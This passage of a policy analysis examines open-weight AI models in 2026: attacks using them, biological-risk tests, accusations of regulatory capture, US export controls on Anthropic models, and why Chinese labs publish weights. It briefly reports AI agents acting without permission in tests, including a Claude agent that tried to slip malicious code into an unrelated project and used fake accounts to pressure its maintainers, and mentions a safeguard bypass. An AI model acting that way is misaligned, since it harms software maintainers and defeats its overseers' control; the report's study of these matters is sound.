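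In other cases nobody has identified a model. The security company Palo Alto Networks saw signs of an AI agent in an attack on a European government agency, because the commands produced output formatted for a model to read easily. It first linked the break-in to PHP2Shell but later withdrew that claim, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026).

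| Incident | AI models or tools named | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean financial institutions | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3, Grok 4.6, Claude Code | Open and probably closed |
| Vapor Panda espionage | DeepSeek, another commercial model | Open, perhaps also closed |
| Takeover of 25 servers | DeepSeek, Kimi, Claude Code | Open and probably closed |
| Break-in through a ConnectWise application, with ARTEX | None | Unknown |
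| European government agency | None, but signs of an AI agent | Unknown |
| Suspected North Korean scanning for PHP2Shell | None | Neither |
| Discovery of PHP2Shell | GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed, used by defenders |
| AI agents that acted without permission during tests and research | Claude models, an OpenAI agent | Closed |

Claude Code normally uses Anthropic's models but can also work with others, including Chinese open ones. Finding a copy on an attacker's machine is therefore good evidence that the attacker was interested in AI, but weaker evidence that the attacker used Claude.

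The last row includes a July test in which a Claude Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated software project. Lake reports that the agent used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainers, who refused. Such cases raise doubts about how companies supervise their own models, but they did not involve misuse by outsiders.

The bank attacks are the best evidence in the table that open models help criminals, but they are poor evidence that the newest and strongest ones do, because the attacker relied mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Vehent calls the models in these campaigns mid-tier, and GLM-5.3 had only a supporting role. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 closed, the attacker would probably have managed without it.

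The incidents give much more support to the fear that AI would automate ordinary break-ins than to the fear that open models would uncover many unknown flaws. None of them shows an open model finding a flaw that attackers then used on a large scale. The attacker who took over the 25 servers had a custom version of the PHP2Shell attack, apparently written with AI, but PHP's maintainers had already published the fixes, and the evidence doesn't show which model was used.

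### Misuse of closed models

Attackers also use closed models, as defenders of open release point out. Microsoft and OpenAI closed accounts belonging to five state-affiliated groups in February 2024. By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted more than forty malicious networks. Anthropic stopped a Chinese state-sponsored campaign in which the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work on its own. Vehent, however, lists these cases to argue that each time the company could end the misuse by switching off the attacker's access, which nobody can do when the model runs on the attacker's own computers.

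But many attackers don't use open models that way. In June 2025 Google found that the Russian group APT28 had written malware that sent prompts to an open model from Alibaba through Hugging Face's online service. Hugging Face could have cut off that access. Running a large model privately is expensive, so attackers often have to choose between saving money and avoiding supervision. Google has seen a China-linked group get around this by installing open models in its victims' cloud accounts and using their computing power.

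Closing an account doesn't always work either, because a criminal could buy access from the same resellers who harvested Claude's answers. A ban slows the criminal down and gives the company a record of what they did. That is valuable, but it is much less than the complete control some opponents of open release attribute to closed models.

Open models also refuse less often than closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the safety organisation SaferAI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped the British and American government testers with attacks without refusing. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's requests, mostly when a task involved taking a finished program apart to see how it works, but it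 complied after the testers asked a few more times. An attacker who uses a closed model has to disguise the request or break it into harmless-looking pieces, which takes time and sometimes fails.

Open-weight models can also be cheaper to use. AISI calculates that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' own prices. V4 Pro did not get as far into the network as the other two, but an attacker who targets 200 organisations and needs only a few successes may prefer many cheap attempts to a few better ones.

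A count of known incidents can't show whether criminals prefer open or closed models. Companies that run closed models can search their records for misuse and often publish what they find. Private use of an open model leaves no such records, so investigators usually learn about it only when the attacker makes a mistake. CrowdStrike could read Vapor Panda's AI transcripts because the group's control server was intermittently exposed to the internet. More careful groups may be using open models unnoticed.

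Under the marginal-risk test, open models are less to blame than the incident reports suggest, because a capable attacker could have carried out several of these attacks with a closed model or by hand. But open weights let an attacker keep going after a company closes the attacker's accounts, and try more targets for the same money. How much extra damage this caused in 2026 is unknown.

### Whether defenders benefit as much

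Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models give ordinary defenders tools that only a few rich organisations would otherwise have. Hugging Face distributes open models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its staff had to use the open model GLM-5.2 in July when closed models wouldn't help them investigate a break-in. Lambert also thinks open models help balance attack and defence.

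The balance between attackers and defenders depends on what happens after someone finds a weakness. Defenders have to repair every important weakness without interrupting the service, while an attacker needs only one that works. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI is making old flaws easier to find and exploit while defence has not sped up. He thinks this may be temporary, because AI could eventually install fixes automatically.

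Some of the most useful defences don't require AI. A bank can stop the kind of attack used in South Korea by making its servers check who owns each record. Such an attack is harder to notice in progress, because the agents send normal-looking requests from dozens of addresses and leave no malicious program to detect. Vehent recommends looking for combinations of weak signs, such as one session that opens the records of an unusual number of customers. Defenders may also have little time to react. In several of the ConnectWise cases, Microsoft saw attackers gain privileged access to cloud systems in under three hours.

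### Biological misuse

The evidence on biological risk comes from tests rather than attacks. The usual fear is that a model could help someone without expert training produce a dangerous pathogen. Some of this risk already exists, because such a person can learn from scientific papers and closed models. Existing defences include the difficulty of obtaining the materials and doing the laboratory work. Defending against any added risk would be slow, because vaccines and treatments take much longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

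OpenAI examined a worst case before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues describe training the model to be as good as possible at biological tasks, with access to a web browser, as a well-equipped attacker might. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, and at most slightly better than open models that people could already download. OpenAI took this into account when it decided to release the weights. Thinking Machines got a similar result in 2026 after removing the safeguards from copies of Inkling.

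Both developers properly carried out the fourth step of the test, comparing their models with the alternatives. But neither model was at the frontier, and both companies were judging their own products.

The results for stronger models are less comforting. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological tasks, according to The Next Web. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use tasks, which involve knowledge useful for both medicine and weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how several closed-model companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help untrained people make biological weapons. If an open model reaches the same level a few months later, its users can remove its safeguards, unless the developer kept the dangerous knowledge out of the training text.

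High scores on written tasks don't prove that a model would help an untrained person in a laboratory, where experiments fail for reasons that no text mentions. To measure the added risk, researchers would have to give one group the open model and another group only the internet and the closed models already on sale, then compare how well each does at harmless laboratory work that resembles the dangerous kind.

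## Whether safety warnings serve commercial interests

If governments restricted open-weight models to prevent hacking or biological attacks, the companies that sell closed models would lose some of their cheapest competitors. Critics therefore accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they ought to govern. People who make this accusation can mean any of three things:

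- The warnings are insincere. The company doesn't believe that open models are as dangerous as it says, and wants to hurt its competitors. Proving this would take something like internal messages that contradict the public warnings.
- The warnings are sincere but convenient. The company believes them, but it would examine the evidence harder if the conclusion hurt its own sales, and it prefers remedies that cost it little.
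- The warnings are sincere, and other people use them. An official or another company takes up a researcher's real concern to justify a rule that the researcher never asked for.

Only an insincere warning is a lie, but a legislator who relies on a convenient one can still end up with a bad law.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained how people with moral aims and people with commercial ones come to support the same rule. While reviewing proposed regulations for the US government, he had found to his surprise that companies sometimes feared he would get rid of rules that cost them money. He compared this with laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned openly for these laws. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they faced no legal competition that day. Regulators were content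 too, since the laws were easy to administer.

Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that the commercial side cares about the details of a rule. Bootleggers wanted a ban on Sunday sales but would never have supported a ban on Sunday drinking. His other example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did the producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, because plants that had to buy scrubbers anyway had less reason to pay for cleaner coal from the West.

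In another of his examples, a company profited from rules it had to obey. In the early 1990s, courts and regulators restricted logging to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres, but the rules also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers, about sixteen times as much. Lumber prices soared and the company's quarterly earnings rose 81 percent, though those gains aren't evidence of whether the owl needed protection.

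The same AI company can have both sincere and commercial reasons to warn about safety. Its researchers may be frightened of what they are building while its sales staff worry about competition from free models, and its lobbyists can draw on both concerns.

### The accusations since 2025

#### OpenAI's proposals to the White House

On 13 March 2025, 52 days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president of global affairs, wrote in the proposals that the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm. He also wrote that Chinese law required DeepSeek to hand over user data, and that DeepSeek's models were more willing to explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud.

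OpenAI listed security requirements that could protect American technology in the data centres of friendly countries, including a ban on Chinese equipment and on models that "violate user privacy and create security risks". The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group, read this as a request to ban a competitor, but the proposal is narrower than that and rather unclear. Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models*, pointed out that OpenAI might have meant DeepSeek's online service, its downloadable models or both.

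OpenAI stated its commercial aims openly. It proposed applying a "commercial growth lens" to export policy, and wanted American diplomats to keep representing American companies' interests in the bodies that set safety and security standards. It wrote that the world needed both open and closed models, and wanted any government controls on weights to favour the spread of American models over Chinese ones. Anthropic raised concerns about R1 in its own submission, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek*.

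#### Sacks and LeCun against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", as 404 Media reports. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

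A week later, Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, answered that the California law, SB 53, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. This is a good answer to the complaint about small companies, but it applies less to large competitors that publish weights, such as Meta at the time.

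In November, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Anthropic had just reported that hackers had used Claude to run a large attack with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy had called for tougher regulation. But the hackers had used Anthropic's own closed model, so the report embarrassed the company and was a poor way to discredit open models.

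#### Ball and Manidis

The launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 set off another argument. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI policy, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in frontier models, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports his fear that a world dominated by such models could end in "full AI communism".

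Ball also forecast official warnings against Chinese models. According to SmarterX's summary, he expected the administration to create regulatory risk around them rather than ban them. Will Manidis, a technology entrepreneur, called this regulatory capture. Ball replied that he was predicting what the government would do, not advocating it.

Ball's forecast was at least partly right, since three US agencies published a warning about six Chinese companies in September. Anyone who knew Washington well might have predicted such a warning without wanting it. Lambert thinks many commentators have an incentive to play down the best open models, but he describes Ball as personally supportive of them.

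Manidis still had a point about the effect of such warnings, whatever Ball intended. If a senior OpenAI employee says that trouble is coming, a bank's lawyers may advise against using a Chinese model, and OpenAI may gain the customer before the government acts.

### Whether the companies accept limits on their own models

A company that wants strict rules only for its competitors probably cares more about competition than danger. In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's closed models, which unintentionally tested whether the company would accept strict rules for itself. According to The Next Web, the restrictions were the first export controls aimed at specific AI models.

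On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before it could give any foreigner access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that an unnamed American company had told officials about a way around the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

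The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June commerce secretary Howard Lutnick allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5 again, according to his letter, as reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The same day, OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it would offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on Anthropic. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the company had promised in return to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

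Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. It said the evidence in this case was a narrow trick that amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws in it. Other models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Applying this standard to everyone would, in its view, stop nearly all new releases.

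The Next Web notes that defenders of open weights made much the same argument in July, that restricting one kind of capable model takes it away only from people who follow the rules. When Anthropic itself faced a vague security warning about its models, it disputed the evidence but not the government's right to stop a dangerous model.

Anthropic's other positions are fairly consistent with this. On 27 July the company published a statement in which Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for weaker ones. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Anthropic had endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. It also joined a petition asking the government to help develop ways to "deliberately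 pace" frontier AI, which would slow its own products too (Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026)).

OpenAI does worse on this test. In the submission that warned about DeepSeek, it asked for a purely voluntary partnership with the government and for protection from state laws on the safety of frontier models. In July 2026 it endorsed a weaker version of the Massachusetts bill, without the six-monthly tests or the attorney general's power to sue. It did agree to delay GPT-5.6, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't quite optimal.

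The owl case is a reason not to make too much of Anthropic's record. Independent tests cost a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars very little, but they might cost a small competitor a lot. Voluntary restraint that costs the company money is better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, which Amodei says has cost it significant revenue, and it kept Claude Mythos Preview from most paying customers. Such decisions are hard to explain if the warnings are insincere, but the warnings could be sincere and still suit the company.

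### Whether the warnings follow competition

Warnings about open models have often come just after the release of a strong one. In its submission after R1, OpenAI wrote that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". Kimi K3 had just come out when OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers in July 2026. Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter, a marketplace with hundreds of models for developers, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and cheap competitors make it harder to promise investors large profits.

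The timing proves less than it seems to, because a stronger open model is both a bigger commercial threat and a bigger danger. Suppose that a company worried only about danger would issue a warning after such a release 80 percent of the time, and a company worried only about sales 90 percent of the time. Someone who had thought the two motives equally likely should then put the chance of the commercial one at

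0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53 percent

which is barely more than before. The percentages are invented, but any two similar ones give a similar result.

Warnings from a time without competition are more informative. In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's founding, Ilya Sutskever emailed Elon Musk that the organisation should become less open as it came closer to building AI. He feared that published research would make it easy for someone unscrupulous to build an unsafe system. This is fairly good evidence that the concern was real, because OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time and the email was private. The company published it eight years later, during its dispute with Musk. In the same email, Sutskever called openness the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

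For Sutskever, at least, the concern about safety came first, but by 2023 competition had become the more pressing reason for secrecy. When he told *The Verge* that sharing so much had been wrong, he added that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He expected safety to become a stronger reason as models became more powerful.

Amodei points out that he set out his current views in an essay six months before July 2026, so he can't have invented them in response to Kimi K3. Competition could still have influenced them, because DeepSeek had already been pressuring American companies for a year when he wrote the essay.

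### How safety laws treat open releases

If closed-model companies had captured the rules, the rules would probably include details that burden open releases without making anyone safer, like requiring scrubbers on plants that burn clean coal. Two California bills, the European Union's AI Act and the 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA can be checked for such details.

| Measure | What it covers | Treatment of open weights |
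|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed in 2024) | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | The original developer stays responsible for most altered copies |
| SB 53 (California, signed in 2025) | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for companies above $500 million in revenue | The same duties as for closed models |
| EU AI Act (2024) | General-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Exempt from some paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk |
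| NTIA report (2024) | Advice to the government, with no legal force | No restrictions for now, but continued monitoring |

SB 1047 is the best example of a rule that would have hurt open developers more than closed ones. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their model, or copies altered by others, from causing a catastrophe. Responsibility passed to someone else only if that person spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning the model, so the original developer remained responsible for smaller changes, which it cannot control after publishing the weights. The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down. An amendment limited this to copies under the developer's control, because otherwise nobody could legally have published the weights of a covered model.

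Companies' positions on the bill don't fit a simple story of regulatory capture. OpenAI opposed it, although it would have burdened open competitors more. Anthropic first asked for changes, then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. Meta, which published its models' weights, also opposed the bill. If OpenAI wanted to use safety laws against open models, it passed up a good opportunity, perhaps because it cared more about avoiding the burden on itself.

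SB 53 dropped these requirements. It makes large developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, whether or not they release weights, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The Decoder writes that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the bill openly, and mentions reports that OpenAI had tried to pressure the bill's supporters with legal threats. The revenue limit burdens established companies and exempts newcomers, which is the opposite of what a bootlegger would want.

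Neither California measure would have had much effect on the Chinese models that worry American companies. By the rough estimates given earlier, pre-training took about 10²⁵ operations for DeepSeek V4 Pro and perhaps 2 × 10²⁵ for Kimi K3. Both are well below the 10²⁶ limit, and both runs probably cost less than $100 million. Elon Musk's closed model Grok 4 is far above the limit, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶. A rule based on training compute mainly affects the leaders, because followers need less compute.

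Under the European law, a developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence can skip some of the technical documentation, but must still follow copyright law and summarise the training data. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk. V4 Pro's pre-training compute is just under the threshold for systemic risk, and K3's is above it. K3 might not qualify anyway, because its licence requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement.

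NTIA's report placed no extra burden on open releases. The American export rule of January 2025 also exempted published weights while controlling the weights of the strongest closed models, though the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. On this evidence, the closed-model companies had gained little advantage from regulation by the middle of 2026, and their own models were the first to face a shutdown.

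#### Why equal tests can have unequal results

Amodei proposes testing open and closed models alike, but the tests would be harder for open models to pass. Suppose the government bans the release of any model that helps with more than 10 percent of a set of dangerous tasks. A strong closed model can help with 60 percent of them, but its filters and refusals reduce this to 2 percent, so it passes. A weaker open model can help with 40 percent. It fails because anyone can remove its safeguards, so the testers have to ignore them.

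This is reasonable if the closed model's safeguards work as well against criminals as they did in the test. If half of the dangerous requests get through in practice, the closed model helps with about 30 percent and should fail as well. The fairness of such a rule therefore depends on how hard the testers try to break the safeguards of closed models. A company with influence over the rules could benefit most by shaping this technical detail, and few voters would notice.

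### Whether the warnings are true

A company's commercial interest in a safety warning is a reason to check it, and outsiders can check several of these warnings. Both sides accept the most basic one, that nobody can recall published weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter supporting open models, concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered copies are difficult to trace.

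OpenAI's claim about user data is true of DeepSeek's own service but not of downloaded copies of its models. Wiggers notes that the open models contain no mechanism for sending data to China. OpenAI treated the service and the weights as one thing, which made a sound warning about the service seem to apply to the weights too.

The incidents of 2026 only partly support the warnings that open models have made hacking more dangerous. LeCun was too dismissive if he meant that highly automated attacks weren't a serious problem, since later cases in South Korea and elsewhere involved them. He may still have been right that people would use Anthropic's report to argue for rules that it didn't justify.

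Amodei's claims in July were more modest than his critics suggested. He agreed that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control, and he called less capable open models a public good. He disagreed with the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. His main example was pandemic viruses, which take years to defend against. He wanted tests to settle the matter.

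He also argued against his company's interest. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, because the criminals responsible are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses, and that it "would protect US AI companies from competition". A week earlier in Import AI, Clark had listed benefits, including a boom in new businesses, alongside the dangers. People who only wanted to frighten legislators would have left these points out.

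Amodei's main worry is that China or another authoritarian state will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. He says this worry applies whether or not the models are open. The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that Anthropic sells its models to the American government and military, so Anthropic's complaint is about which state has the technology. The firm thinks this complaint may be correct as American policy but "is not a safety argument". The objection is useful because safety framing can make a foreign-policy preference sound like a technical finding. A reader in India or Brazil may accept all of Amodei's evidence about viruses and still not want to help the United States stay ahead.

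A company's motive matters most when outsiders have to take its word. Outsiders must rely on Anthropic for its counts of distillation, but Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

### The interests of those who defend open models

Microsoft's letter appeared on 24 July 2026, shortly after reports that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models. It began with 25 companies, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. Willison counted 235 by early August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios observes in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that how a company makes money often predicts its position.

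Chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell more chips when more organisations run their own models. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) estimates that the best version of K3 needs a cluster of Nvidia chips costing several million dollars, and concludes that the model's success was good news for Nvidia's shareholders. Cloud companies such as Amazon, CoreWeave and Together AI rent out machines for running open models. Venture investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and Foundation Capital own shares in startups that pay for AI, so they would like it to be cheap. Restrictions on open models would first hurt their developers, such as Mistral and Reflection.

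Even some of the people who supply evidence on the subject have signed. They include Hugging Face, CrowdStrike and Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects.

The signatories also want the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared training data and tools. Some of that money would probably go to the chip makers and cloud companies that signed. The signatories accept rules "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which for most of them would mean no new costs until something had gone badly wrong. Their claim that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety is no better supported than the warnings they object to.

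Yandle's account fits this coalition just as well. University researchers and free-software groups make the moral case, and companies with products to sell do much of the organising. In a July statement to Axios, Sacks called for a "pro-innovation" approach and warned against rules driven by fear and by "companies seeking regulatory capture" (*Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). He is a venture capitalist, and investors can profit from light regulation as well as strict rules.

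LeCun has been even-handed about restrictions on AI models. In June 2026 he compared the American restrictions on Anthropic's models to a ban on the printing press, TechCentral.ie reports. He was defending access to Anthropic's closed products even though he had accused the company of trying to shut out open ones.

### OpenAI's own open models

OpenAI is the hardest company to classify. In August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss, after its worst-case safety tests. Earlier that year, Altman had admitted that OpenAI might have been on the "wrong side of history" about openness, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025). In July 2026 OpenAI warned Washington about powerful open models, but a few days later it signed Microsoft's letter, as did Google. Anthropic was the only leading American developer of closed models that didn't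 sign.

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss suggests that the company doesn't simply want to get rid of open models. But gpt-oss posed little threat to OpenAI's sales, since it was well behind GPT-5, which came out the same week. Altman said he was excited for the world to build on free American technology "based on democratic values", so the release also served to draw developers away from Chinese models. OpenAI gave up nothing by signing the letter, which doesn't commit its signatories to any particular release.

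OpenAI may welcome open models only as long as they stay weaker than the ones it sells, or it may think that only weaker models are safe to publish. Its behaviour is equally consistent with both explanations. Telling them apart would require seeing how OpenAI responded to an open model that threatened its sales but had passed demanding safety tests.

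## Why Chinese companies give their models away, and who uses them

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai don't make chips or run large cloud businesses, so they can't profit from free models the way Nvidia and Amazon do. Yet they publish models that probably cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and competitors can download them. Takshashila's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) points out that several explanations may be true at once. They lead to different forecasts, because a company that publishes to win customers might stop once it has them, while one that publishes on principle would continue.

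### The companies' reasons

Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, who directs its product strategy, says Z.ai's leaders changed their minds after DeepSeek published R1. They realised that a company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money from its own service. Cheung and Wang report that he compared this to making a cake bigger before eating any of it. He also said that Americans wouldn't accept a service hosted by a Chinese company, so Z.ai had to publish its weights to enter their market.

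Li's explanation is believable because it accounts for a change in what Z.ai did and because he admits a weakness. It also fits ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which keeps its Doubao model closed. Doubao is one of the most widely used models in China, and ByteDance doesn't need publicity to find users.

Alibaba sold Qwen 3 Max and the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only as a service, then published the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8 Max in August 2026. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute in January between Alibaba's technical team, which wanted to publish everything, and managers, who cared more about revenue from the service. The terms for Qwen 3.8 look like a compromise, since Alibaba, like Moonshot AI, now seeks a share of the revenue of outside companies that host the model.

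When chips are scarce, a company loses fewer sales by publishing its model's weights. Within 48 hours of Kimi K3's launch, demand came close to the limit of Moonshot AI's machines, according to 央视网's *焦点访谈｜开源共享赋能创新 中国AI智惠世界* (2026), a Chinese state television report. Suppose a company has machines for 100 customers and 300 want its model. If it publishes the weights and 150 of them go to other hosts, it still has more customers than it can serve, and it can charge the hosts a fee. A company with machines for all 300 would lose half its sales. Companies that are short of chips still need some other reason to publish.

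Some developers say they believe in openness. Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder, wrote in an internal memo that frontier AI should stay broadly accessible and that real safety comes from participation, sharing and oversight, according to The Next Web's *Zhipu's founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*. The memo came shortly after reports that Beijing was considering restrictions, so he wasn't just repeating the official line. But his company's flagship model was closed two years earlier, when openness seemed to offer less commercial advantage.

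Park, writing for the news site Forkast, sees the release of GLM-5.2 as deliberate positioning by Z.ai. The company promised "technical access without borders" when it released the model, four days after the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models. Z.ai could have chosen the slogan and perhaps the date in response to the ban, but it must have trained the model well before then.

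Nathan Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese labs in the spring of 2026 and asked researchers why they publish their models. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he describes them as practical people who wouldn't insist on publishing every model. They told him they want to support the open-source community and that outside developers give useful feedback on published models. A company can also keep a privately fine-tuned version for its own products.

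Competition at home probably also pushes Chinese companies to give their models away. In a comment that Willison (2025) quotes, Lambert noted that some of them began building general models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many came close to the best open models within six months. Even Meituan, a delivery company, trains its own, whereas a similar American company would buy a service. In such a market, a developer that keeps its model closed has to charge for something that several rivals offer for free. Chinese companies also have a reputation for not paying for software, although Lambert expects them to spend more freely on AI. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the researchers Lambert met gave other reasons.

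Cheung and Wang see a national strategy behind the releases. Published weights let Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to popular models, which weakens Nvidia's hold on AI software. The weights may also spread Chinese standards in developing countries. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, calls this "using technology to carry rules". His article shows what one supporter hopes to gain, but it isn't evidence that officials told companies to publish.

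Lambert heard many mentions of government help but couldn't tell how much it mattered. He saw no sign that top officials influenced technical decisions, and concluded that there was "no master plan". But a reader who claimed to work at one of the labs replied that staff may have hidden their rivalries from a visitor like him. They could have hidden official pressure too. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) concludes that government support played a substantial role in the success of Chinese open models but wasn't the only cause.

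The actions of Alibaba and ByteDance are better evidence than any of these opinions. Both kept strong models closed while officials were praising open source, so the government evidently doesn't require companies to publish their models. Most likely, companies began publishing them for commercial reasons and the government supports them because it benefits.

### What Beijing says and does

President Xi Jinping set out China's official position at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. He began by urging countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He then said that AI must be "secure and controllable", with laws, monitoring and emergency plans to prevent misuse. Near the end, he called for better measures "to forestall loss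 of control".

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. In Tech Policy Press, he disagrees with the many people who took the speech as a full endorsement of open weights. Xi has paired development with security since 2014, and the phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 government plan, before modern language models existed.

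The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* notes that Chinese officials use "open source" loosely, even for chip designs, so the government could restrict model weights and still claim to support open source. That claim would now be a little awkward, because in November the Communist Party's main newspaper wrote that, for AI models, the term primarily means open weights (People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026)).

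#### What might make Beijing restrict releases

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban. Anyone using a model to reach many Chinese people would have to use platforms that check identities and monitor what users write, and running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks a cyberattack or a demonstration that a model could help make a biological weapon would be more likely to change officials' minds. If people traced a disaster to a Chinese model, China's reputation could suffer as it did over Covid.

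Officials may also expect American companies to run into new dangers first, which would give Beijing time to block a similar Chinese release. The longer the lag, the more time Beijing would have. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after the first closed model at its level, so users of the closed model could have given at most 64 days' warning.

Cheung and Wang add a security argument for openness. If the Chinese government, banks and armed forces have a model's weights, they can run it offline on classified data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. This explains why Beijing wants Chinese institutions to have the weights, but a company could supply them without making them public. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that officials are calm for a different reason, which is that few people have enough computing power to threaten China with such a model, and the United States, which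 has enough, already has better models.

Beijing has nevertheless begun to prepare controls. In early summer 2026, the Commerce Ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both closed and open, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Two of the people who described the talks said any limits might apply only to future models. Z.ai has since published the weights of GLM-5.3.

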